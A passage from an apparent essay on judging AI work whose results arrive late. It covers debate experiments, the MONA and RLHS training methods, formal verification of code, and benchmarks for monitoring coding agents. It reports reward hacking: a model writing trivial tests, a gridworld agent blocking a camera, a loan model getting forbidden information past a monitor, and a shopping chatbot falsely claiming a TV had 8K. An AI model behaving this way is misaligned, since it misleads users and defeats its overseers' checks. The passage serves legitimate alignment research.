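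Yan and Lipton acknowledge that the result is only as good as the goals. They also assume that every goal is reachable and that the system learns over many attempts whose results the overseer sees. Here the council has to approve the steps before anyone takes them, and whether a dam is the right goal depends on the statements about 2050 that the council can't settle.

### What experiments have tested

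Recent experiments show that AI criticism can help a weaker judge, though not reliably. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger AI model solve programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker one judge whether the solutions were right. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence. In the other two, it made no clear difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Letting the solver and critic respond to each other produced no measurable further improvement.

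Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the council could test both conditions on old plans whose flaws it already knows.

Debate may help people more than it helps AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments, in which people chose between a true and a false statement. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is a substantial gain, but people were still wrong very often, since guessing would have scored 50%. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer did not improve accuracy. In weighted votes by groups of people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with debate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet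 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The form of the discussion also affects judges' results. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

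In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the true answers. But when the researchers did not limit the length of the critic's objections, it learned to win almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long texts. They had to limit its objections to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain a complicated flaw. A critic trained to win can therefore mislead the council as well as protect it.

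These experiments all used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. None tested claims about the future. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026), AI systems debated macroeconomic events, but the measures included how often the systems referred to one another and how far they reached consensus, not whether they were right.

Researchers could test debate on forecasts that resolve within a few months. A judge would give a probability before and after each debate, and the researchers would later compare the two Brier scores. An improvement would be a good reason to use debate when forecasting next year's water demand. Like advisers' short-run records, it would be much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050.

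## Training AI on foreseen results instead of observed ones

Even after hearing the best possible debate about the city's water in 2050, a judge has to decide before 2050. The developers who train the planner also have to reward or penalise its plans long before the results exist. Two training methods from 2025 take opposite approaches to this problem. MONA rewards each step for how promising it looks to the overseer beforehand and ignores what happens later, while RLHS simulates the later outcomes and shows them to the overseer before asking for a judgement.

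### Rewarding each step for its promise

Both methods are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward by doing something its developers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, mainly addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which the system needs at least two steps to get the reward. For example, a planner might first propose the measures the council will use to judge the water plan, and then write the plan. If the measures are easy to satisfy, a poor plan will score well.

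Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this. In each situation s_i, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)], with the sum running over all later steps j.

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the whole sum with a judgement:

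r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a).

The instantaneous reward r_I is the reward the action receives immediately. The non-myopic approval r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the council scores sound measures at 0.8 and easy ones at 0.6. A plan scores 0.5 when judged by the sound measures and 1.0 when judged by the easy ones. Ordinary training without a discount adds the two scores, which gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for sound measures and 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 for easy ones, so the planner learns to propose easy measures. MONA trains the first step only on the score for the measures, 0.8 or 0.6, so the planner learns to propose sound ones.

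The general reason, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that an agent has an incentive to control something only if doing so can change the quantity it is trained to maximise. Under MONA, the planner's first step still affects the reward for its second, but that later reward doesn't count when the first step is trained, so the planner gains nothing by using the first step to increase it. The planner still gains by making the overseer overrate the current step, which MONA doesn't prevent.

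### Ten copies of one easy test

In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was allowed and its expected answer was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The score did not depend on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code earned a reward for the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character.

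Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems, ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the code influence how the model learned to write tests. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

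After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions were writing better code, but the ordinary one was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the words in a text, it tested only single words, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, on a problem about sorting a list, the ordinary version wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA version's program sorted it. Leaving out the sorting also saved the ordinary version eight characters, worth 0.016. Later, the ordinary version wrote programs that always returned the same value.

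The ordinary version earned more reward in training, but the MONA version did better on tests the researchers had kept back, so a developer who saw only the training rewards would have chosen the wrong one.

MONA's rewards gave the model no reason to write thorough tests, since nobody scored coverage. The variety in the model's tests probably came from habits it already had. MONA removed a reason to write bad tests, which is valuable, but a planner without those habits would also need an overseer who can recognise a good test.

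Another experiment, on loan applications, gave a similar result. Ordinary training taught a model to get forbidden information past a monitor, while MONA avoided this.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences in a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole in the corner, but it earns 1 point for every box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. Because there are two boxes, the agent can block the camera with one and then push both into the hole. An honest solution that takes six steps would earn 0.94 points, while cheating in fifteen steps would earn 1.85.

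The researchers knew what the right behaviour was, so they calculated the approval from a perfect solution that pushes in only one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from their published data. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA even corrected an agent that started out cheating every time, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

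The researchers also tried versions between MONA and ordinary training by counting rewards a limited number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead tended to make the agent better at the task, but beyond a certain distance it began to cheat. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do well. Even with large errors, they found a distance at which it did well without cheating. The safe distance was longer if the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A developer who doesn't know which trick to expect can't calculate that distance, so they would have to guess cautiously.

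Real overseers don't have a perfect solution on which to base their approval. Heath replaced that solution with a simple model trained on examples to predict whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about learned approval, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Most settings also had only one run, and no run lasted more than 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

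### The price of move 37

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An expert scoring each move beforehand would have given this one a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

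In Go, giving up strategies that nobody understands would only weaken play, because the rules define exactly what winning means. A water plan that nobody understands could be brilliant, or it could score well on the council's measures while leaving the city short of water, and the council may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up the brilliant plan to avoid the bad one. How much is lost depends on how many good strategies cannot be explained. The choice between an AI adviser and an AI chief executive involves a similar trade-off.

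The planner wouldn't be limited to what the city's engineers would have done themselves. Suppose the approval for opening a gate exactly matches how well things would go if an expert engineer took over afterwards. The planner chooses the action with the highest approval, and the engineer's own choice is always among its options, so it does at least as well as she would. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for whole sequences of decisions. A planner that compares a thousand gate settings could therefore beat an engineer who has time to compare only three, as long as she can judge the settings when she sees them.

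### One very large step

MONA can't prevent a trick that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A step lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, so a complete 30-year water plan written in one go is a single step. For such a plan, MONA only rewards the planner for producing something the council likes.

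Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. At the dam, the planner could adjust one gate at a time. The council could also divide the planning into a survey, a shortlist of sites and a design, and judge each separately. But dividing the planning doesn't reduce the size of the decision to build, which still commits the city to one valley.

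Farquhar and colleagues also say MONA is not guaranteed to prevent even tricks that take several steps. A step that looks good may happen to set up a later trick, or the model may pursue a goal it acquired elsewhere in training.

The MONA paper describes the method as probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, since developers could usually notice reward hacking and correct it. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of countermeasures, says that reward hacking often appears without anyone directly prompting or training for it. This makes it riskier to wait before using MONA, although much of that hacking may happen in single steps, where MONA wouldn't help.

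### Judging after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a problem that MONA leaves open, that an AI system can make the overseer too optimistic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. If people rate advice right after hearing it, the model can earn a better rating by raising their hopes. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the rating comes after a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next, has simulated what the person does with the advice and how it turns out.

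Let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the benefit they can expect if the world is in state s and they act on what they now believe. Liang and colleagues define two values:

- The foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the person considers possible.
- The hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over the states that the world model considers possible.

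A salesman's talk can change the first average by changing what the customer believes about a product. As long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, the talk can't change what the world model predicts about the product. It can still change what the customer buys, and the rating then reflects how that purchase turned out.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. The customer needed one feature and chose among three products, but only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Two of the televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and the list gave no resolution for the third,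 at $1,010. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the third also had 8K, and the customer chose it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which scores 1, while the $1,860 one would have scored about 0.77.

For most of this work, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the world model. Training a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings gave an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training with hindsight instead gave a satisfaction of only 0.41 but raised the benefit to +0.18, still far below the maximum of 1.

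Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots based on another model, Llama-3-8B. Each participant used one of the two versions, rated it, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **First rating (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after the outcome (1 to 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
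| **Average benefit (−1 to 1)** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Share who regretted their decision** | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the chatbots almost the same, so they couldn't tell at the time which one was misleading them. This is good evidence that developers shouldn't rely on immediate ratings of advice. The study is much weaker evidence about decisions with distant results, because the outcome depended on a fact already in the list of features, and nobody had to predict anything about the next thirty years.

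Simulating such a long period raises a problem of its own. If the simulation stops after N steps, Liang and colleagues show that the results it leaves out can change the comparison between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. Suppose each step is a year and γ is 0.95. A simulation with N = 1 leaves out up to 90% of the largest possible difference between two plans, and one with N = 30 still leaves out up to 20%. Running it longer reduces this gap, but it also relies on predictions further ahead, which are usually less accurate.

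Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, although the choice scored only about 0.81. The simulation had shown how the purchase turned out, but not what the customer could have bought instead. A council that saw only a simulated future with the dam could likewise be satisfied without learning that mending the pipes would have been cheaper.

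### When the simulator shares the planner's mistakes

Liang and colleagues also used the chatbot's own model as the world model. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but the average benefit was still +0.12, compared with +0.18. They argue that errors in the world model don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them.

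This is a good argument about deception, but both systems can still miss an honest mistake. Suppose the planner and the simulator both rely on the official survey, which missed the silt that the river carries during floods. In the simulation, the reservoir still has more than half its capacity after 25 years and the councillors are pleased, but the real reservoir would be full of silt by then.

Training can make such a mistake more harmful. The planner can't change how the simulator makes predictions, but its recommendation determines which future is simulated. Suppose that new wells would score 0.6 both in the simulation and in reality, while the dam would score 0.8 in the simulation but 0.3 in reality. Training then teaches the planner to recommend the dam. Training favours plans that the simulator overrates, just as optimising against an early indicator favours plans that the indicator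 overrates. This problem was unlikely to appear in the shopping experiment, because the outcome depended on a listed feature.

Using several simulators could help if their mistakes differ. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes simulated users built on several models. AI judges compare the simulated users' behaviour with that of the user in a real conversation, and the differences help to improve the description of the user that the simulators work from. The council could similarly have its simulators reproduce the history of older reservoirs. This would test their predictions about silt better than their predictions about future voters, and a survey error common to all of them would remain.

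Simulated people can be wrong in a particular direction. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* tested language models meant to act as students with a specific misunderstanding.

In the 2026 paper, models that received feedback dropped the student's misunderstanding and solved the problem afresh, whether or not the feedback had addressed that misunderstanding. Models that were better at solving problems simulated the students less faithfully. A more capable model might therefore simulate residents who respond to higher water prices more sensibly than the council's real residents would.

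World models are improving where developers can check their predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models trained to predict what an agent will see after each action, such as a web search. The developers report high accuracy and have used the models to train other agents. They can compare a predicted search result with the real one within seconds, but they can't check a prediction about a reservoir in 2050 until that year.

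An accurate simulation also has to be used properly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that AI agents with access to a world model often didn't consult it, and sometimes misread its simulations when they did. RLHS avoids the first problem because the developers run the simulation every time. But an AI judge could still misread the results, and so could an AI that summarises thirty simulated years for a councillor.

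### What each method needs from the overseer

Combining the methods by letting the overseer watch a simulation before giving the approval that MONA requires could bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this in the loan experiment, where they let a fixed copy of a model make the final decision and based the approval on the result. The reward hacking came back because the agent learned to write its summaries in a tone that pushed the fixed model towards the decision that earned the most reward. In the same way, a planner could word its report so that the simulated council makes later choices that score well on the council's measures.

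For this reason, they think it is safer for very capable systems to rely on foresight, with other methods, such as scalable oversight, to guard against tricks within a single step. Liang and colleagues' results show how badly unaided foresight can fail, even in shopping for televisions. Neither experiment settles which danger is greater for a water plan, because the loan experiment's reward favoured the forbidden behaviour and the shopping experiment's outcome was easy to define.

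AI assistance can improve the overseer's foresight, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this depends on what the assistant predicts. If the council asks a forecaster how satisfied it will be with the plan in ten years, the forecaster may notice that the planner's measures will hide the leaks and correctly answer "very". The council would then approve the trick without knowing about it. It would do better to ask how much water the pipes will lose, and to ask for reasons its engineers can follow.

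MONA therefore needs an overseer who can recognise a useful step before seeing where it leads. An experienced engineer can probably do this for most gate settings, but she can't approve a dam site for the right reasons if she doesn't know how fast the valley will silt up. RLHS requires less foresight from the overseer, and could help councillors who are easily swayed by a confident presentation. But its world model must be accurate about the factors that decide the outcome, and someone has to check that it is, which for the reservoir means sending people to measure the river during a flood.

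## Large codebases: what proofs, tests and review can settle

Engineers can't yet measure the silt a dam will hold in 2050, but the program that will operate its gates then may already exist. A program's behaviour depends on its code and its inputs, so an engineer who has the code can settle some questions now about how it will behave in 2050.

### A proof that covers every future week

Suppose the dam has two gates, A and B, and opening both at once would flood a road downstream. The control software accepts four commands, which open or close either gate, and it ignores a command to open one gate while the other is open. A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. Here it is:

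after any sequence of commands, at least one gate is closed.

Testers can't try every sequence of commands, because there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of just 20 commands (4^20). A proof needs only 12 cases, one for each of the four commands in each of the three safe positions (both gates closed, only A open, and only B open). In each case, the engineer checks that the command doesn't leave both gates open. Both gates start closed, so if every case passes, the software can never open both at once, however long it runs.

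Weekly trials would have taken thousands of years to show that the planner was safe enough at the gates. The proof about the two gates follows from the code, so it requires no trials.

Real programs have too many cases for a person to check, so engineers write the proof in a formal language and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI systems well. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small piece of code that people have verified. The council could then accept a proof from a planner far more capable than its own engineers, much as the weak verifier in an interactive proof can rely on a powerful prover.

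Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the seL4 proof as showing that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

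### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use, for example to compress files.

Lim and colleagues explain that the project avoided writing specifications by using the fuzz harnesses that many libraries already have. A fuzz harness is a short test program that passes random bytes to a library to try to make it crash. The project combined each harness with its library into one program and asked Claude to prove that this program never crashes, whatever bytes it receives. The engineers had added checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes, so the proof covers those errors too.

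When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version instead. A model could make this task easy by removing the parts of the library that might crash. To discourage that, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and recorded every patch for auditing.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Random testing would probably have missed some of them, such as those that appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The checker verifies the proofs automatically, so hardly anyone has to read them.

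The guarantee covers only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, which is much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. It doesn't cover faulty hardware or code that a program loads while running. Some of these limits are already being overcome. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

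Proving that a program never crashes is also a modest result. Some harnesses also test, for instance, that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original, and a proof then covers that too. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. A standard like that is an unusually good specification because many people have read and used it for decades, whereas the city's billing system has no comparable specification.

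### A correct proof about a faulty library

Lim and colleagues use a small invented library to show how a correct proof can still miss a bug. The library opens a block of data, reads pieces of it on request, and closes it. It should limit each read to the data left in the block, but by mistake it limits each read to the size of the whole block. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

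The harness for this library reads only once. On the first read, the remaining data is the same size as the whole block, so the program never fails and the proof succeeds. Any ordinary program that reads twice can still hit the bug.

For 29 of the real libraries, Lim and colleagues measured what share of the functions each library offers appear in its harness. The average was 22.1%, and for Varnish, a program that speeds up websites, the share was 0.7%. A council told that its software had been "verified" might reasonably assume that the harness included more of the functions.

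Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write broader harnesses, which turn the random bytes into any sequence of calls that the library's documentation allows. These harnesses include 89.3% of the functions on average, and running them as ordinary tests has already exposed new bugs. Proving them is harder, because a proof needs a fact that stays true after any number of calls, like the list of safe gate positions. In the invented library, the fact would be that the reading position never passes the end of the block. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge for others to prove.

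Someone also has to check that a harness allows the right calls. Lim and colleagues checked theirs by hand and found this quick, but they left out two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each because no one could have properly reviewed a harness that large. AI has made proofs so easy to produce that reading the specification may now take more work than proving the code meets it.

### Specifications that don't mean what people think

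The council could let an AI system write the specification too. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give several reasons for caution. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real program.

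Another example is a deliberately false arithmetic step, which states that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. An AI system translated the step into formal language but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof of the false statement would pass the checker. Similarly, it would be easy to prove that the gates are safe whenever the water is both above ten metres and below five.

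A second AI system can catch some of this, for example by looking for a case that satisfies the assumptions. If it found none, the council would know that the theorem might not apply to any case. But in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. The project with Theorem mostly avoided the problem because it generated its specifications mechanically and proved that the compiled program itself met them.

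A specification can also match exactly what the council wanted and still be wrong. In the worst flood in a century, the operators may need both gates open to save the dam, and the software will prevent this, as the proof guarantees. An experienced engineer might have foreseen this problem, but it would be much harder to foresee that in 2045 the city will move the road and build a school there.

### Bugs that stay hidden for decades

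In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its careful attention to security. Unlike in the silt example, the evidence was complete from the start, and a good enough reviewer could have found the bug on the day the code was written. More capable assistance can remove this kind of delay entirely.

AI assistance in finding security flaws has improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found less than 20% of the known flaws in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. AI now finds possible flaws faster than people can confirm them. In six months of scanning important software, Anthropic collected over 29,000, but people had managed to review only about 6,000. At that pace, the remaining 23,000 would take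 almost two more years.

Memory errors are comparatively easy to confirm because they crash the program or trigger an alarm in a monitoring tool. Logic bugs usually do neither. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. For example, a billing system can charge one household for its neighbour's water without producing an error. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model can often guess an unwritten rule from the surrounding code, but someone who knows what the software is for may have to judge whether the guess is right.

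A clean review is still weak evidence that code has no flaws. Anyone who reviewed the OpenBSD code before 2026 and missed the bug would have reported that the code was fine.

### Code that works today and is hard to change later

Software can pass every test and still be hard to build on. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites literature in which maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task and run the tests once, so a clumsy fix can score as well as a clean design. Even for single tasks, the tests may be too weak. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that a substantial share of reported successes on the benchmark SWE-bench came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data.

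*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight stages. In one, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later stages it has to add two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally three further languages. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the later stages or the tests. An agent that built its first version around Python has to rewrite much of it.

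None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages. Tests for earlier features are repeated at every later stage, so one early mistake can make a model fail all the stages that follow. Without the repeated tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Stronger models have appeared since, so current figures are probably higher.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. They gave each function a weight,

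weight = C × √L,

where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, which weighs 200, and ten functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 4, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 200 out of 400, or 50%. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

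| | Agents' code | 473 open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Average erosion** | 68% | 34% |
| **Average verbosity** | 44% | 19% |
| **Share of runs or projects in which erosion rose** | 77% | 53% |

In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had handled seven settings with seven nearly identical blocks of code instead of one shared block.

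The council cares about how much the next change will cost, and these figures are only proxies for that. Orlanski and colleagues did find that the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last, though later stages may simply be harder. The proxies are also easy to improve without improving the software, which can mislead an overseer who looks only at erosion. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid sloppy code, its erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the average for the open-source projects, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

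### Replaying changes that have already happened

Chen and colleagues tested how well agents maintain code against needs that arose later in real projects' histories. They took 100 stretches of history from 68 open-source projects, each covering 233 days and 71 changes on average. The agents start with the version at the beginning of a stretch and have up to 20 rounds to reach the behaviour of the version at the end. In each round, one agent looks at which of the later version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements, and another agent changes the code to meet them.

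The score is a weighted average,

Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i,

in which a_i is the share of the gap between the old and the later version that the agents have closed after round i. If γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose that one agent closes 60% of the gap at once and stays there, while another reaches 20%, then 60%, then 90%. With equal weights, the first agent wins by 60 to 57. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the second wins by 71 to 60. The order of real models changed in this way too, so a company choosing a coding agent could get a different answer depending on how far ahead it looked.

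With most of the 20 models, the agent broke something that had worked before in more than three quarters of the tasks. With two Claude Opus models, it did so in fewer than half. Newer models from the same company always scored higher than older ones, so developers seem to be making agents better at maintenance. Still, Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates on *SWE-Milestone* (2026) fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own work across 98 milestones.

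Most of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as line length and naming, better than the human programmers did, but all 20 did worse than the programmers on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. Reviewers who judge code by how tidy it looks may therefore overestimate how easy it is to maintain.

Replays like these give developers outcome feedback in hours about changes that originally took months. They are good evidence about which agents tend to write maintainable code, but weaker evidence about the city's own billing system, since Chen and colleagues knew what the later version had to do and the council doesn't know what its successors will want. The replays also cover less than a year on average, and the city wants to use its software for thirty years.

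### Deciding what people should look at

An agent that builds a large system makes thousands of choices, and a councillor can consider perhaps a few dozen of them. Some of the choices matter a great deal. For example, if the agent leaves out households with incomplete meter readings, the forecast of water demand will be too low, but no test will fail.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to find out whether an AI monitor can pick out such choices and point to the evidence for them. It has three parts:

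- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted conditions from a project's requirements. The monitor has to notice that the code settles questions which the requirements now leave open.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a project that contradict its documentation but pass all its existing tests. One example is a program that should count only exact answers as correct and now also accepts similar ones.
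- FeedbackTrace uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to find the decision that caused it.

On the real sessions, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect. Human reviewers reached agreement on 93 of the 100 sessions, so the decisions don't seem especially controversial once someone has found them. The difficulty is finding them among everything else the agent did.

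Sun and colleagues improved most of the scores for every model by organising the material first. Their method uses fixed rules rather than AI to group each request with the actions and answers that followed it. It also keeps a link to the original record, so a person can check the monitor's warning against what the agent did.

The real sessions contain only decisions that a user objected to soon afterwards. If an agent chose a way of storing data that will cause trouble in ten years, the user probably didn't object that day. So a monitor that did perfectly on FeedbackTrace could still miss the decisions whose consequences come latest.

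### Which failures have to wait

The failures that the city might find in its software differ in what someone would need in order to catch them beforehand.

| Failure | What would reveal it in advance |
|---|---|
| **Checkable now** | |
| The gate software opens both gates. | A proof about the code. |
| A badly formatted file crashes the billing system. | A proof, or automated tests with many random files. |
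| **Checkable with more help** | |
| Some households pay for their neighbours' water. | An AI reviewer that works out the unwritten rule, and an official who confirms it. |
| The demand forecast leaves out incomplete meter readings. | A monitor that finds the decision, and a councillor who judges it. |
| **Dependent on future needs** | |
| A new kind of tariff requires rewriting half the code. | Knowing that the city will want such a tariff. |
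| The system can't exchange data with a regional water authority founded in 2041. | Knowing that there will be one, and what it will require. |

AI can still reduce the risk that a design won't suit future needs. Before accepting the billing system, the council could have agents try to add fifty plausible features to copies of it, such as a discount for large families or a limit on use during droughts, and see how much work each one takes and what it breaks. If most of them require changes in forty places, the design is probably bad whichever features the city ends up wanting. The council would learn this in days instead of decades. The trial gives little information about a change that nobody thought to include, but a design that copes with fifty different changes is more likely to cope with another.

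## Research programmes: judging a direction before it has paid off

The council could try fifty features on a copy of its billing system because it had some idea of what the city might want. Research is harder to test in advance, since people do it to find out things they don't know. Suppose the city wants a cheaper way to keep silt out of its reservoir. An AI system proposes 200 research projects, from planting trees on the slopes upstream to flushing the silt out through low gates, and the city can afford three. It has to choose them before there are any results, and a bad choice may not look bad for years.

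Most of the evidence on how well people and AI systems make such choices comes from AI research, where many experiments finish within days or weeks and researchers can compare forecasts with results.

### What reviewers missed before the experiments

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of the same research ideas before and after someone carried them out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, each small enough to finish in three months. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. In an earlier study, reviewers who didn't know which were which preferred the AI system's ideas.

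Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details, such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 experts, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and the code.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI system's ideas, before | AI system's ideas, after |
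|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| **Excitement** | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| **Overall** | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

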